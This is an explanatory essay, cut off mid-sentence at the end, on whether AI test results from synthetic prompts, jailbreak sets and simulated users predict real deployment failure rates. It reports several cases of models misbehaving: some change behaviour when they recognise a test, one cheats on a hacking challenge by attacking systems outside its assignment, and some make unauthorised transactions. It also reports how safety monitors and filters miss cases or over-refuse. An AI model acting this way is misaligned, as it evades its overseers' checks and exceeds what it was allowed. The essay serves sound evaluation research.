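# How far AI test results on synthetic prompts carry over to real use

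## What does it mean for a test result to carry over to real use?

Before releasing a language model, a developer runs it on a set of test inputs and counts how often it responds badly. The developer then publishes the counts, usually in a system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), and customers, journalists and regulators read them as a description of the product. But users send the released model different inputs, such as homework, broken code, medical worries and, occasionally, attempts to extract instructions for a crime. A test result carries over to real use to the extent that people can learn from it how the model responds to what users send.

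Two mixes of inputs matter. The test distribution, written Q, is the mix of inputs that an evaluation uses. The deployment distribution, written P, is the mix that a released system receives from its users. For any input x, let f(x) be the probability that the model's response to x counts as a failure. The failure rate in the test is the average of f over the test's inputs, and the failure rate in deployment is the average of f over what users send:

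$$R_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,f(x) \qquad\qquad R_P = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

Each input weighs in according to how common it is in the mix. A success rate works the same way, with successes counted instead.

A grader decides which responses count as failures, and its mistakes affect the measured failure rate. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model working from written instructions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable responses on hateful content drops from 94.3% for the previous model to 86.8%. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. A grader that works on one kind of text also may not work on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked model graders against 6,442 human-verified samples and found them only slightly better than chance, on average, at judging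 responses to adversarial attacks.

It also matters whether a rate counts prompts or responses. Bandana Kaur, a researcher at a security company, gives an example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

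### Where test inputs come from

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains examples of all the main sources of test prompts. A synthetic prompt is an input that a person writes or a model generates for testing, not because a user needs an answer. In one test, OpenAI gives Astra a task that calls for a web search while the search tool is unavailable, and checks whether Astra admits that it can't search. An adversarial prompt is an input written or chosen because it is likely to make a model fail. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that other models generated when instructed to break earlier GPT models.

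A simulated user is a language model that plays the user over several turns and responds to what the tested model says. OpenAI uses simulated users for conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Replay starts from real past conversations. The tester keeps the conversation up to and including the user message that the model must answer (the prefix), removes the old reply and has the new model write one. OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent.

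These categories overlap. OpenAI's simulated users are adversarial by design, and its Challenging Prompts test set is adversarial but not synthetic. It consists of real user prompts selected because earlier models had answered them badly. Only replay of a representative sample is meant to make Q resemble P.

### What differs between the test and the world

The obvious difference between tests and real use is the inputs. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real people had sent to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble what actual attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check this.

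A test can match real use in its inputs but differ in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools the model can call and the software around the model.

OpenAI tested several models in simulated workplaces, with and without a confirmation policy that tells the model when to ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, caused an unintended outcome such as an unauthorised transaction in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. Sol did slightly better than Luna, a smaller model in the same family, without the policy (18.8% against 19.7%) and slightly worse with it (8.0% against 7.2%). The differences between Sol and Luna are small and may be noise, but they show how a change in instructions could reverse the ranking of two models on the same tasks.

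Users get the version with the policy. In other cases, users never get the tested configuration. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a model that runs on people's own devices, where the vendor's claims are about a private, specialised add-on but outside developers can ship only the general base model. The tested system can also be less protected than the one people use, as when OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the filters that screen responses in the live product.

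A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is being tested. A model can only recognise a test from its inputs and surroundings, but I treat this separately because a test can match real use in topic and difficulty and still be recognisable by its format. The direction of the resulting error is not obvious. OpenAI notes that good behaviour under test may not reflect how aligned a model is, and that careless behaviour may come from a model's mistaken belief that it is in a toy environment. One check is to compare how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in live traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a model called Beam, and adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

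### Rate, direction and ranking

People who cite a test result may be making any of three claims. The first is that the absolute rate carries over, so a rate of 2% in the test means about 2% in deployment. The second is just that the direction of change carries over, so a new model that fails less often than the old one in the test will also fail less often in use. The third is that the ranking carries over, so several models stand in the same order in both places.

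A perfect forecast of every rate would also give the correct direction and ranking, but an approximate one would not necessarily do so. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, scores forecasts by multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and true rates divided by the smaller. An error of 2× means the forecast was half or double the true rate. The study separately scores directional accuracy, which is how often a test correctly predicts whether a failure will become more or less common with the next model. Harassment in ChatGPT traffic rose by a factor of 1.1, from 56.0 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 63.4 with GPT-5.4. A forecast that is off by 2× is no use for detecting a change that small.

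A test can get every rate wrong and still put the models in the right order. *RealSWE* (2026) gave seven models programming tasks in their original form and again as realistic user requests, which leave out some of the information. All seven solved fewer tasks when given the realistic requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average, so the original success rates were too high. The ranking partly held. One model, MiMo V2.5 Pro, moved from fourth place to second, and it gained 3.7 points on one of the models it overtook, more than chance would readily explain (95% interval 0.7 to 7.3). A change in ranking could come from the models or from how the tests were built, so *SSP-Bench* (2026), which compares rankings from fixed and newly generated safety tests, treats disagreement as a reason to investigate.

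Comparisons between models are also skewed when testers select prompts that older models failed on. An older model will look worse than a newer one on those prompts even if the two fail equally often overall. OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on the jailbreak set in the Astra card because the attacks were designed to break earlier models. Half of the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which guards against Astra having learned the attacks but doesn't remove its advantage over the older models.

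The measuring procedure must also stay fixed. OpenAI estimated harassment at about 56 per 100,000 conversation turns for GPT-5.5 and, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), at 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The second figure is less than a sixth of the first, but OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it compared the two models under the same procedure. It had changed its simulation pipeline between the two system cards, and it warns that the earlier estimates are not comparable with the later production figures.

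### A worked example

Suppose there are only two kinds of prompt, hostile and ordinary, and that nothing differs between test and deployment except how common each kind is. A model fails on 10% of hostile prompts and 0.02% of ordinary ones. The test is 90% hostile, while in deployment one prompt in a thousand is hostile. The rates are then

$$R_Q = 0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 0.02\% \approx 9.0\%$$

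$$R_P = 0.001 \times 10\% + 0.999 \times 0.02\% \approx 0.03\%$$

The test rate is about 300 times the deployment rate, even though the model behaves the same way on each kind of prompt in both settings and the grader makes no mistakes.

Now the developer trains a new model that fails on 5% of hostile prompts and 0.04% of ordinary ones.

| | Hostile prompts | Ordinary prompts | Test | Deployment | Test ÷ deployment |
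|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 0.02% | 9.0% | 0.03% | about 300 |
| New model | 5% | 0.04% | 4.5% | 0.045% | about 100 |

The test score halves, and users see 50% more failures. Ordinary prompts contribute almost nothing to the old model's test score but two thirds of its failures in deployment, so the test barely registers the place where the new model got worse. The break-even point is a mix with about 0.4% hostile prompts: any test with more than that favours the new model, and any test with less favours the old one. Here the absolute rate, the direction and the ranking all fail to carry over. A developer who had learned the factor of 300 from the old model and divided the new score by it would forecast 0.015%, a third of the true rate, and would announce an improvement. (Whether better-fitted corrections can avoid this is a question for later.)

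The numbers are invented, but real gaps can be this large. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced harassment in response to 21.0% of the relevant Challenging Prompts and in 63.4 of every 100,000 production responses, a ratio of about 330. Test and production rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures involving sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the Challenging Prompts but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 in production. Something other than the selection of difficult prompts probably contributed to this reversal, because replaying ordinary traffic also forecast a fall.

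### Zero failures

Even a perfect score on hundreds of difficult prompts does not show that a model will rarely fail on easy ones in deployment. If a model has no failures on 520 independent prompts, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate on the test distribution P is below 0.57%. But Kaur points out that this result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption that links P to the deployment distribution Q. The failures may all lie in a region of inputs that is extremely rare in the test and makes up nearly all of deployment.

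For a less extreme case, imagine a model that fails on every request in Welsh but none in English, and a test written entirely in English. The test will find zero failures whether it has 500 prompts or 5 million. The failure rate in deployment will be at least the share of requests that are in Welsh, which can't be determined from the test results.

What would a linking assumption look like? The simplest is that P and Q are the same. A weaker one is that no kind of input is more than M times as common in deployment as in the test, and that the model fails equally often on each kind in both settings. Then the deployment rate is at most M times the test rate:

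$$R_P = \sum_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x)\,f(x) \;\le\; M \, R_Q$$

With M = 10, the limit of 0.57% on the test becomes 5.7% in deployment, which is weak but better than no limit. This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input found in deployment also occurs in the test. The Welsh speakers' inputs occur in deployment but not in the test, so no finite M is large enough. Evidence for such an assumption has to come from outside the test score, for example from looking at what users actually send.

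A model can have a perfect test score and still fail in real use. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both scored 0.0% failures on the Challenging Prompts for extremism, but the failure rate in production rose from 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Such failures are still rare, but the rate increased more than fivefold. In another test, Astra could cheat on a hacking challenge by attacking a planted system outside its assignment. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 55.4%, but OpenAI says this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

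### Why run stress tests, then?

Hostile tests are still useful. Williams and colleagues distinguish between evaluations that developers use to find out how a model responds under pressure in very rare situations and those they use to estimate how often it will misbehave in deployment. The first kind deliberately uses a distorted mix of inputs. In the worked example, a tester who sampled real traffic would need about 10,000 prompts to expect one failure on a hostile prompt, while the stress test yields nine failures per hundred prompts. The developer can examine each of those nine and try to fix it. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of it, no matter how many harmless responses the model gives.

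Difficulty also keeps a test useful as models improve. OpenAI introduced its Challenging Prompts because recent models were scoring close to the maximum on its earlier tests, and it built them around cases that existing models still handled badly. OpenAI states in its system cards that error rates on these prompts do not represent average production traffic. A stress test like this can reveal what goes wrong, but how often it goes wrong in real use has to be measured another way.

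## Do results on synthetic prompts hold on real ones?

Most synthetic prompts aren't attacks. Developers generate them because a product has no users yet, or because real examples of what they want to test for are scarce. They hope the prompts are similar enough to real ones for the results to carry over. Some researchers have checked this by comparing synthetic prompts with real ones, and others by scoring the same system on both.

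### How different are the prompts?

Kaur found low similarity between harmful-request benchmarks and real queries, but measured it by shared vocabulary, so two prompts with the same meaning but different words would count as different. To check for this, Kaur repeated the comparison with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers, and the result hardly changed. Prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other (0.18 on vocabulary) and 0.055 to the real queries (0.057 on vocabulary), which came from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M.

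Some of this gap is unavoidable, because prompts about one subject will resemble each other more than they resemble a broad mix. Kaur also measured distances between whole collections. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as they were from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that using both benchmarks does not get a tester much closer to covering deployment. But these results are also a reason for caution about the distance measure, since it places two collections of harmful requests as far apart as harmful requests and everyday chat. Because the real queries come from ordinary use, none of these figures measures how close the benchmarks are to real attacks.

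Even a perfect measure of distance would not tell us how far a failure rate will move. The difference between the deployment rate and the test rate is

$$R_P - R_Q = \sum_x \bigl(P(x) - Q(x)\bigr)\, f(x)$$

A distance between prompts depends only on P and Q, while the change in the failure rate also depends on f, the model's probability of failing on each input. If a model fails on 2% of every kind of input, its failure rate will be 2% in both places no matter how different the prompts are. Distance can only limit the change. Let d be half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no input in common. Then

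$$|R_P - R_Q| \;\le\; d\,\bigl(f_{\max} - f_{\min}\bigr)$$

where the bracket is the gap between the model's failure probabilities on its worst and best inputs. This limit is rarely useful. Users almost never type the exact words of a test prompt, so d is close to 1 for nearly any test, and most models have some inputs on which they nearly always fail and others on which they nearly never do.

Measures of text similarity avoid the problem of exact matches, but they may not predict where a model fails. Adding "not" to a question changes only one word but may reverse the correct answer, whereas adding "please" to every prompt probably affects few answers. Measuring how much a result changes between synthetic and real prompts requires scoring the same system on both.

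### A university chatbot

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) did this for MiNIonek, a chatbot that answers students' questions at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. MiNIonek uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds relevant documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. The study scored the search component.

For the synthetic test, Kucia and Gawlik had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs, using its default interface. For the real one, they asked students which questions about their studies they had recently needed answered. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students. The questions came from the students' own needs, but the students gave them in a survey rather than to a chatbot.

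The generated questions differ from the students' questions in five ways. They average 15.7 words, while the students' questions average 6.8. A typical generated question asks what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while a student just writes "Timetable?".

The topics differ too. The three most common topics make up 59.0% of the students' questions but 37.3% of the generated ones. Class schedules account for 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones, while the generator produced about four times too many questions about internships. It produced none about the academic calendar, which accounts for 7.5% of the students' questions, so reweighting the generated questions cannot show how the system handles that topic.

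Students also need fewer pages. The generated questions draw on 165 sources, while the students' questions that a page could answer draw on only 53. One page, the university's academic calendar, answers a quarter of those student questions.

The fourth difference is whether the documents answer the question. They answer every generated question, because the generator started from the documents. But 157 of the students' 322 questions (49%) had no single page that answered them. Some depended on personal circumstances or live data, and others were too vague. The right response to such a question may be to refuse, ask for details or refer the student to a person, and the synthetic test includes no questions of this kind.

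The fifth difference is in the scores. Kucia and Gawlik measured Hit@5, which is how often the right page was among the top five search results. They could measure this only for the 165 student questions that had a right page. They tried three configurations: two that use dense search, which compares embeddings, in different databases (ChromaDB and Qdrant), and a hybrid that adds BM25, which matches keywords.

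| Configuration | Synthetic questions | Students' questions | Difference in points (95% interval) | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, dense | 82.0% | 52.7% | −29.3 (−37 to −22) | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, dense | 84.9% | 54.5% | −30.4 (−38 to −23) | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 89.6% | 52.7% | −36.9 (−44 to −29) | 2.70 |

The absolute rate clearly doesn't carry over. The hybrid misses the right page for 10.4% of synthetic questions and 47.3% of students' questions, so anyone who used the synthetic failure rate as a forecast would be off by a factor of 4.5. (Measured on successes, the multiplicative error is only 1.7, which is a reason to check what a reported error refers to.)

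The size of the synthetic set doesn't explain the drop. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions, and the hybrid scored at least 82.4% on every one. The mix of topics doesn't explain it either, since the drop remained after they controlled for topic and appeared in six of the seven largest shared topics. The exception was class schedules, where students' keywords easily matched the main schedule page and the generated questions were needlessly complicated. A developer who reweighted the synthetic results to match the topics students ask about would therefore still overestimate performance on real questions, because the questions also differ within each topic.

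Even the 54.5% may overstate how well the search component works. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would also score 54.5% on the students' questions, against 23.3% on the synthetic ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because whoever writes such a program has to know beforehand which pages are popular. Still, it shows that a score on real questions can come largely from many people asking for the same thing.

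Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking inverts, with the hybrid first on synthetic questions and dense search in Qdrant first on real ones, so a developer who relied on the synthetic test would pick the wrong system. The evidence for an inversion is weak. On 165 real questions, scores of 54.5% and 52.7% correspond to 90 and 87 correct results, a difference of three. If the measure is how often the right page comes first in the list, the hybrid is ahead by one question. The data do show that the hybrid's 4.7-point advantage on synthetic questions over dense search in the same database doesn't carry over to real ones. That is enough to justify the conclusion that the hybrid is the wrong choice, since it takes 1.7 times as long per query. All three configurations score about the same on real questions, which is why the one that scores best on synthetic questions has the largest gap between its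 synthetic and real scores.

The likely reason is that keyword matching works better when a question contains many keywords. A generator that wrote short questions might have produced a smaller gap. Some tools let the tester specify the expected mix of questions, but the tester has to guess that mix. The survey also has weaknesses, since people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot, and several questions from one student are not independent.

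Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so it would reveal a 30-point drop but wouldn't show which of two similar systems is better.

### Probes trained on synthetic text

Developers also use synthetic prompts to build monitors for deployed models. Some of these monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). Probes take little extra compute because the model computes those numbers anyway.

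In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise situations where a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training texts. The researchers then tested the probes on more synthetic texts and on six outside datasets, including doctors' reports, social media posts and conversations with chatbots.

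They report results as AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen high-stakes text higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The probes scored above 0.99 on synthetic test data and about 0.916 on average on the outside datasets. This means the probes put fewer than one pair in 100 in the wrong order on synthetic texts, and about eight in 100 on the others.

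A probe with an AUROC of 0.916 can still perform poorly at the threshold a developer would need. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes texts, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. They conclude that it could not serve as the only monitor where false alarms affect users directly, but could select cases for a more expensive monitor to examine.

The outside datasets are also easier than live traffic in some respects. McKenzie and colleagues discarded ambiguous texts and balanced each dataset so that half the texts were high-stakes. The share of high-stakes texts doesn't affect AUROC, but it strongly affects the proportion of alarms that are correct. With a 43% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 98% of alarms would be correct in a balanced dataset. If only one text in a hundred were high-stakes, about 30% would be correct.

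At least two of the six datasets don't come from real use. ToolACE is itself synthetic, and Aya Redteaming consists of prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful behaviour. The drop from 0.99 to 0.916 is therefore mostly evidence about moving to unfamiliar text. The drop from moving to a live product could be larger or smaller.

In the same study, text distance does not seem to explain the drop. McKenzie and colleagues measured how far each dataset's word frequencies were from those of the synthetic training data, on a scale where 0 means identical. The probes scored 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, the closest dataset at 0.82, but 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations at 1.77. A more plausible explanation for the lower score on Aya is that its texts are hard to judge. When pairs of human annotators labelled small samples, they agreed on 58% of the Aya texts and 80% of the HH-RLHF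 texts.

Some errors come from word associations that a probe can learn from synthetic data. "Emergency" was among the words that best predicted a high-stakes label in the training data. The probe classified a message about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Other errors come from missing context. A routine request for a stock price becomes high-stakes if the model is supplying prices to a trading firm, and the probes often missed such cases.

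Adding just 32 real samples from the outside datasets to the training data improved the probes. Even with 256 such samples, probes trained first on synthetic texts did better than probes trained on the real samples alone. So synthetic data can be useful for training even when test scores on it greatly overstate performance on real data.

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with language models they had prompted or trained to do the same job. On Aya Redteaming, the probes clearly beat every alternative except Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the comparison. On the social media posts, which concern mental health, the probes lost to almost all the alternatives, and the researchers don't know why. How monitors rank can depend on which real data the tester picks.

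### Can synthetic data forecast its own limits?

A developer with no real data might hope to estimate how well a monitor will handle unfamiliar conversations by generating several kinds of conversation, training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) tested this method on generated conversations and then on samples from existing datasets, for three things that a developer might want to monitor.

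| What the probe detects | AUROC within generated samples | AUROC within existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Replies harmful to a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The table shows whether a forecast made with generated text would have been right. It doesn't show how a probe trained on generated text performs on real text, because the probes in each column were trained and tested on the same source of data. The forecast is too high in every row. In the last row it would badly mislead a developer, since 0.80 suggests a monitor with some value and 0.59 is close to guessing. The forecast does put the three rows in the right order, which is encouraging, but three items would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

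Some measurements also suffer more than others when the training data lacks a kind of conversation that users turn out to have. Checkervarty removed one kind of conversation at a time from the generated training set and tested the probe on the missing kind. For high-stakes situations, the probe kept 95% of the improvement from the full set. For instruction-following, it kept about two thirds, and only about half when the training samples came from existing datasets. An unjustified refusal and an answer that contradicts a supplied document are both failures to follow an instruction, but training a probe to spot one evidently doesn't help it much to spot the other.

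### False alarms in a live product

The studies so far used surveys and existing datasets. Anthropic has published figures from its own traffic for constitutional classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and responses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model generates training examples for the filters from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The question is how often filters trained largely on synthetic text block harmless conversations.

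An early prototype held up well against people Anthropic paid to attack it, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Testing against attackers could not have revealed this, because attackers don't send ordinary requests. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and varied the training data more. An improved version had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. A further version, which covers only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

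To choose the thresholds for this last version, Sharma and colleagues limited false alarms on two public datasets, WildChat and OR-Bench. WildChat contains real conversations, while OR-Bench is a synthetic set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On OR-Bench, they allowed the filters to add at most 5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. If the filters came close to that limit, OR-Bench overstated the effect on production traffic by a factor of about 13, but the actual increase on OR-Bench could have been much lower.

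OR-Bench could plausibly overstate how often a filter fails in real use, because it concentrates on prompts that a filter is likely to get wrong. That would be the opposite of the error in the Warsaw study, where the synthetic questions were easier for the system than the real ones. Synthetic prompts can make a system look better or worse than it is, depending on how they were chosen, so real use is not always harder.

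The average over all traffic also hides differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions. These make up a far larger share of a chemistry student's prompts than of Claude.ai traffic as a whole, so 0.38 points is probably too low an estimate for that student.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on live conversations without blocking anything. They also set the thresholds of earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Because these figures belong to different systems, they don't show that WildChat overstates false alarms by a factor of two. To measure how false alarm rates differ between WildChat and production traffic, Anthropic would have to run one filter with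 one threshold on both.

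## Do simulated users give the same results as people?

A fixed list of prompts can't test a whole conversation, because what a user writes next depends on the model's last reply. Testers can pay people to hold the conversations, but this is slow and expensive, so they often use simulated users instead. The results carry over only if a simulated user makes the task about as hard for the tested model as a real user would. Several research groups have checked this by giving the same tasks to simulated users and to people.

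### How τ-bench works

Two of these comparisons use *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline.

The agent is a language model with a written policy and a set of tools for looking up and changing records in a database. The customer is a second language model, originally GPT-4, with private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. A program then checks whether the database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent told the customer everything they needed to know. The score is

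$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent must pass both checks.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent succeeds if the return of the water bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can use any wording and ask its questions in any order.

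This check works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues wrote instructions for the customer, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on them, and rewrote them until they found no ambiguities. A bad conversation can still pass, for example if the agent returns an item without getting the confirmation that the policy requires.

The simulated customer makes mistakes too. In one conversation it accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking its features. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that agents have to cope with this. That's true, but only a comparison with people can show whether real customers make the same mistakes as often.

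Results also vary from run to run. GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the shop tasks on average, but its chance of solving the same task eight times in a row was below 25%.

### Shopping tasks in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They picked three tasks from each level, 18 in all, and each participant did four of them with GPT-4o still as the agent.

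The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with US participants. Its average success rate with simulated customers on the same tasks was 50%, because the tasks were chosen at six simulated success rates spaced evenly from 0% to 100%. The two averages differ by only about 5 points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

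To stop such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues use a version of expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \,\bigl|\,s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\,\bigr|$$

Here s is the success rate at difficulty level i, measured with either people or simulated customers, and w is the share of human conversations at that level. An error of 0 would mean that the two success rates agree at every level. For US participants, the error was 15.1 points.

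The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and the user alone for 40.0%. When the customers were people, those shares were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and could overlook how often people leave something out or misread what they were told.

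The choice of simulator also affects the score. On all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the tasks in training, and Seshadri and colleagues can't tell which. The 8.9-point difference is larger than the gap between first and third place in the original τ-bench results for the shop (61.2% and 56.5%). Comparing two agents' scores can therefore be misleading if the agents were tested with different simulated customers.

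### How much of the pattern is regression to the mean?

A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about one time in three, just through bad luck. Its success rate would probably be higher on new runs, even with the same simulated customer. This is regression to the mean: extreme results that are partly due to luck tend to be less extreme the next time. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to state their simulated success rates, so some gap between the simulated and human results would have appeared even if people had behaved exactly like the simulated customers.

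How large would it be? Suppose that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and that runs are independent. A task with k successes in five runs then has an expected true success rate of

$$E[p \mid k] = \frac{k+1}{7}$$

This gives 14% for tasks with no successes, so regression to the mean could account for nearly half of the rise from 0% to 30.8%. For tasks with three successes it gives 57%, which accounts for only 3 points of the 21-point drop. Regression to the mean may even have raised the success rate on these tasks, because the GPT-4o agent's rate with GPT-4o customers was higher across all shop tasks, at 67.8%.

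The drop to 39.0% is therefore either a real difference between people and simulated customers or chance in which tasks were chosen. Each level had only three tasks, so their average true rate could easily be 10 points away from the expected rate. Using more tasks would help tell which, but adding participants would hardly help, since the US participants already held roughly 150 conversations per level.

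Averaged over all six levels, the same calculation gives a calibration error of about 9 points from regression alone, more than half of the 15.1 points. The assumption of an even spread is rough, but another result from the study fits it. Seshadri and colleagues re-ran the 18 tasks after telling the simulated customer to be less polite, and 11 changed level, which they took as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But if the re-run also used five attempts per task, about 11 would be expected to change level by chance even with the same prompt.

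Testers can avoid this problem cheaply by sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring the simulated success rate with another.

### Which users does the simulator stand in for?

Regression to the mean can't explain differences in success between groups of people, because every group's tasks came from the same set of 18. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The average success rate with simulated users was 50%, which was almost exactly right for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second.

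The gap in success remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so other differences between the groups could partly explain the gap. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the lower figure comes from only 22 people. Errors in the details of orders seem to explain part of the gap. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English.

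For the comparison between countries, all participants were aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Calibration error (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success rate between countries are small enough to be due to chance. The average success rate alone is a poor check. For example, the Indian participants' success rate is within 4 points of the simulated 50%, but their calibration error is as large as any group's in the table.

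### 31 simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people in the United States do all 165 τ-bench tasks between them, in three batches, so that each task had three human conversations. They then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

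The AI being tested succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, up to 77.8%, but lower with the four models that their developers had specially trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to those four models' difficulty in following the customer's instructions, rather than to greater realism.

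The simulated customers behaved differently from people in four respects:

- **Style.** People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 1.0% of the time. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%.
- **Information.** Simulated customers tended to give the details of their case early and in full. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, one person just typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in complete sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished that task in three turns and the person in eight.
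- **Uncertainty.** GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear. Another simulator, UserLM-8B, hardly ever did.
- **Reaction to errors.** People complained or repeated themselves. GPT-4o more often switched politely to another approach.

Zhou and colleagues identify most of these behaviours by matching words and patterns, an approximate method. Their figures on reactions to errors cover all of a customer's messages, including those that don't follow an error.

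They combine the results into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

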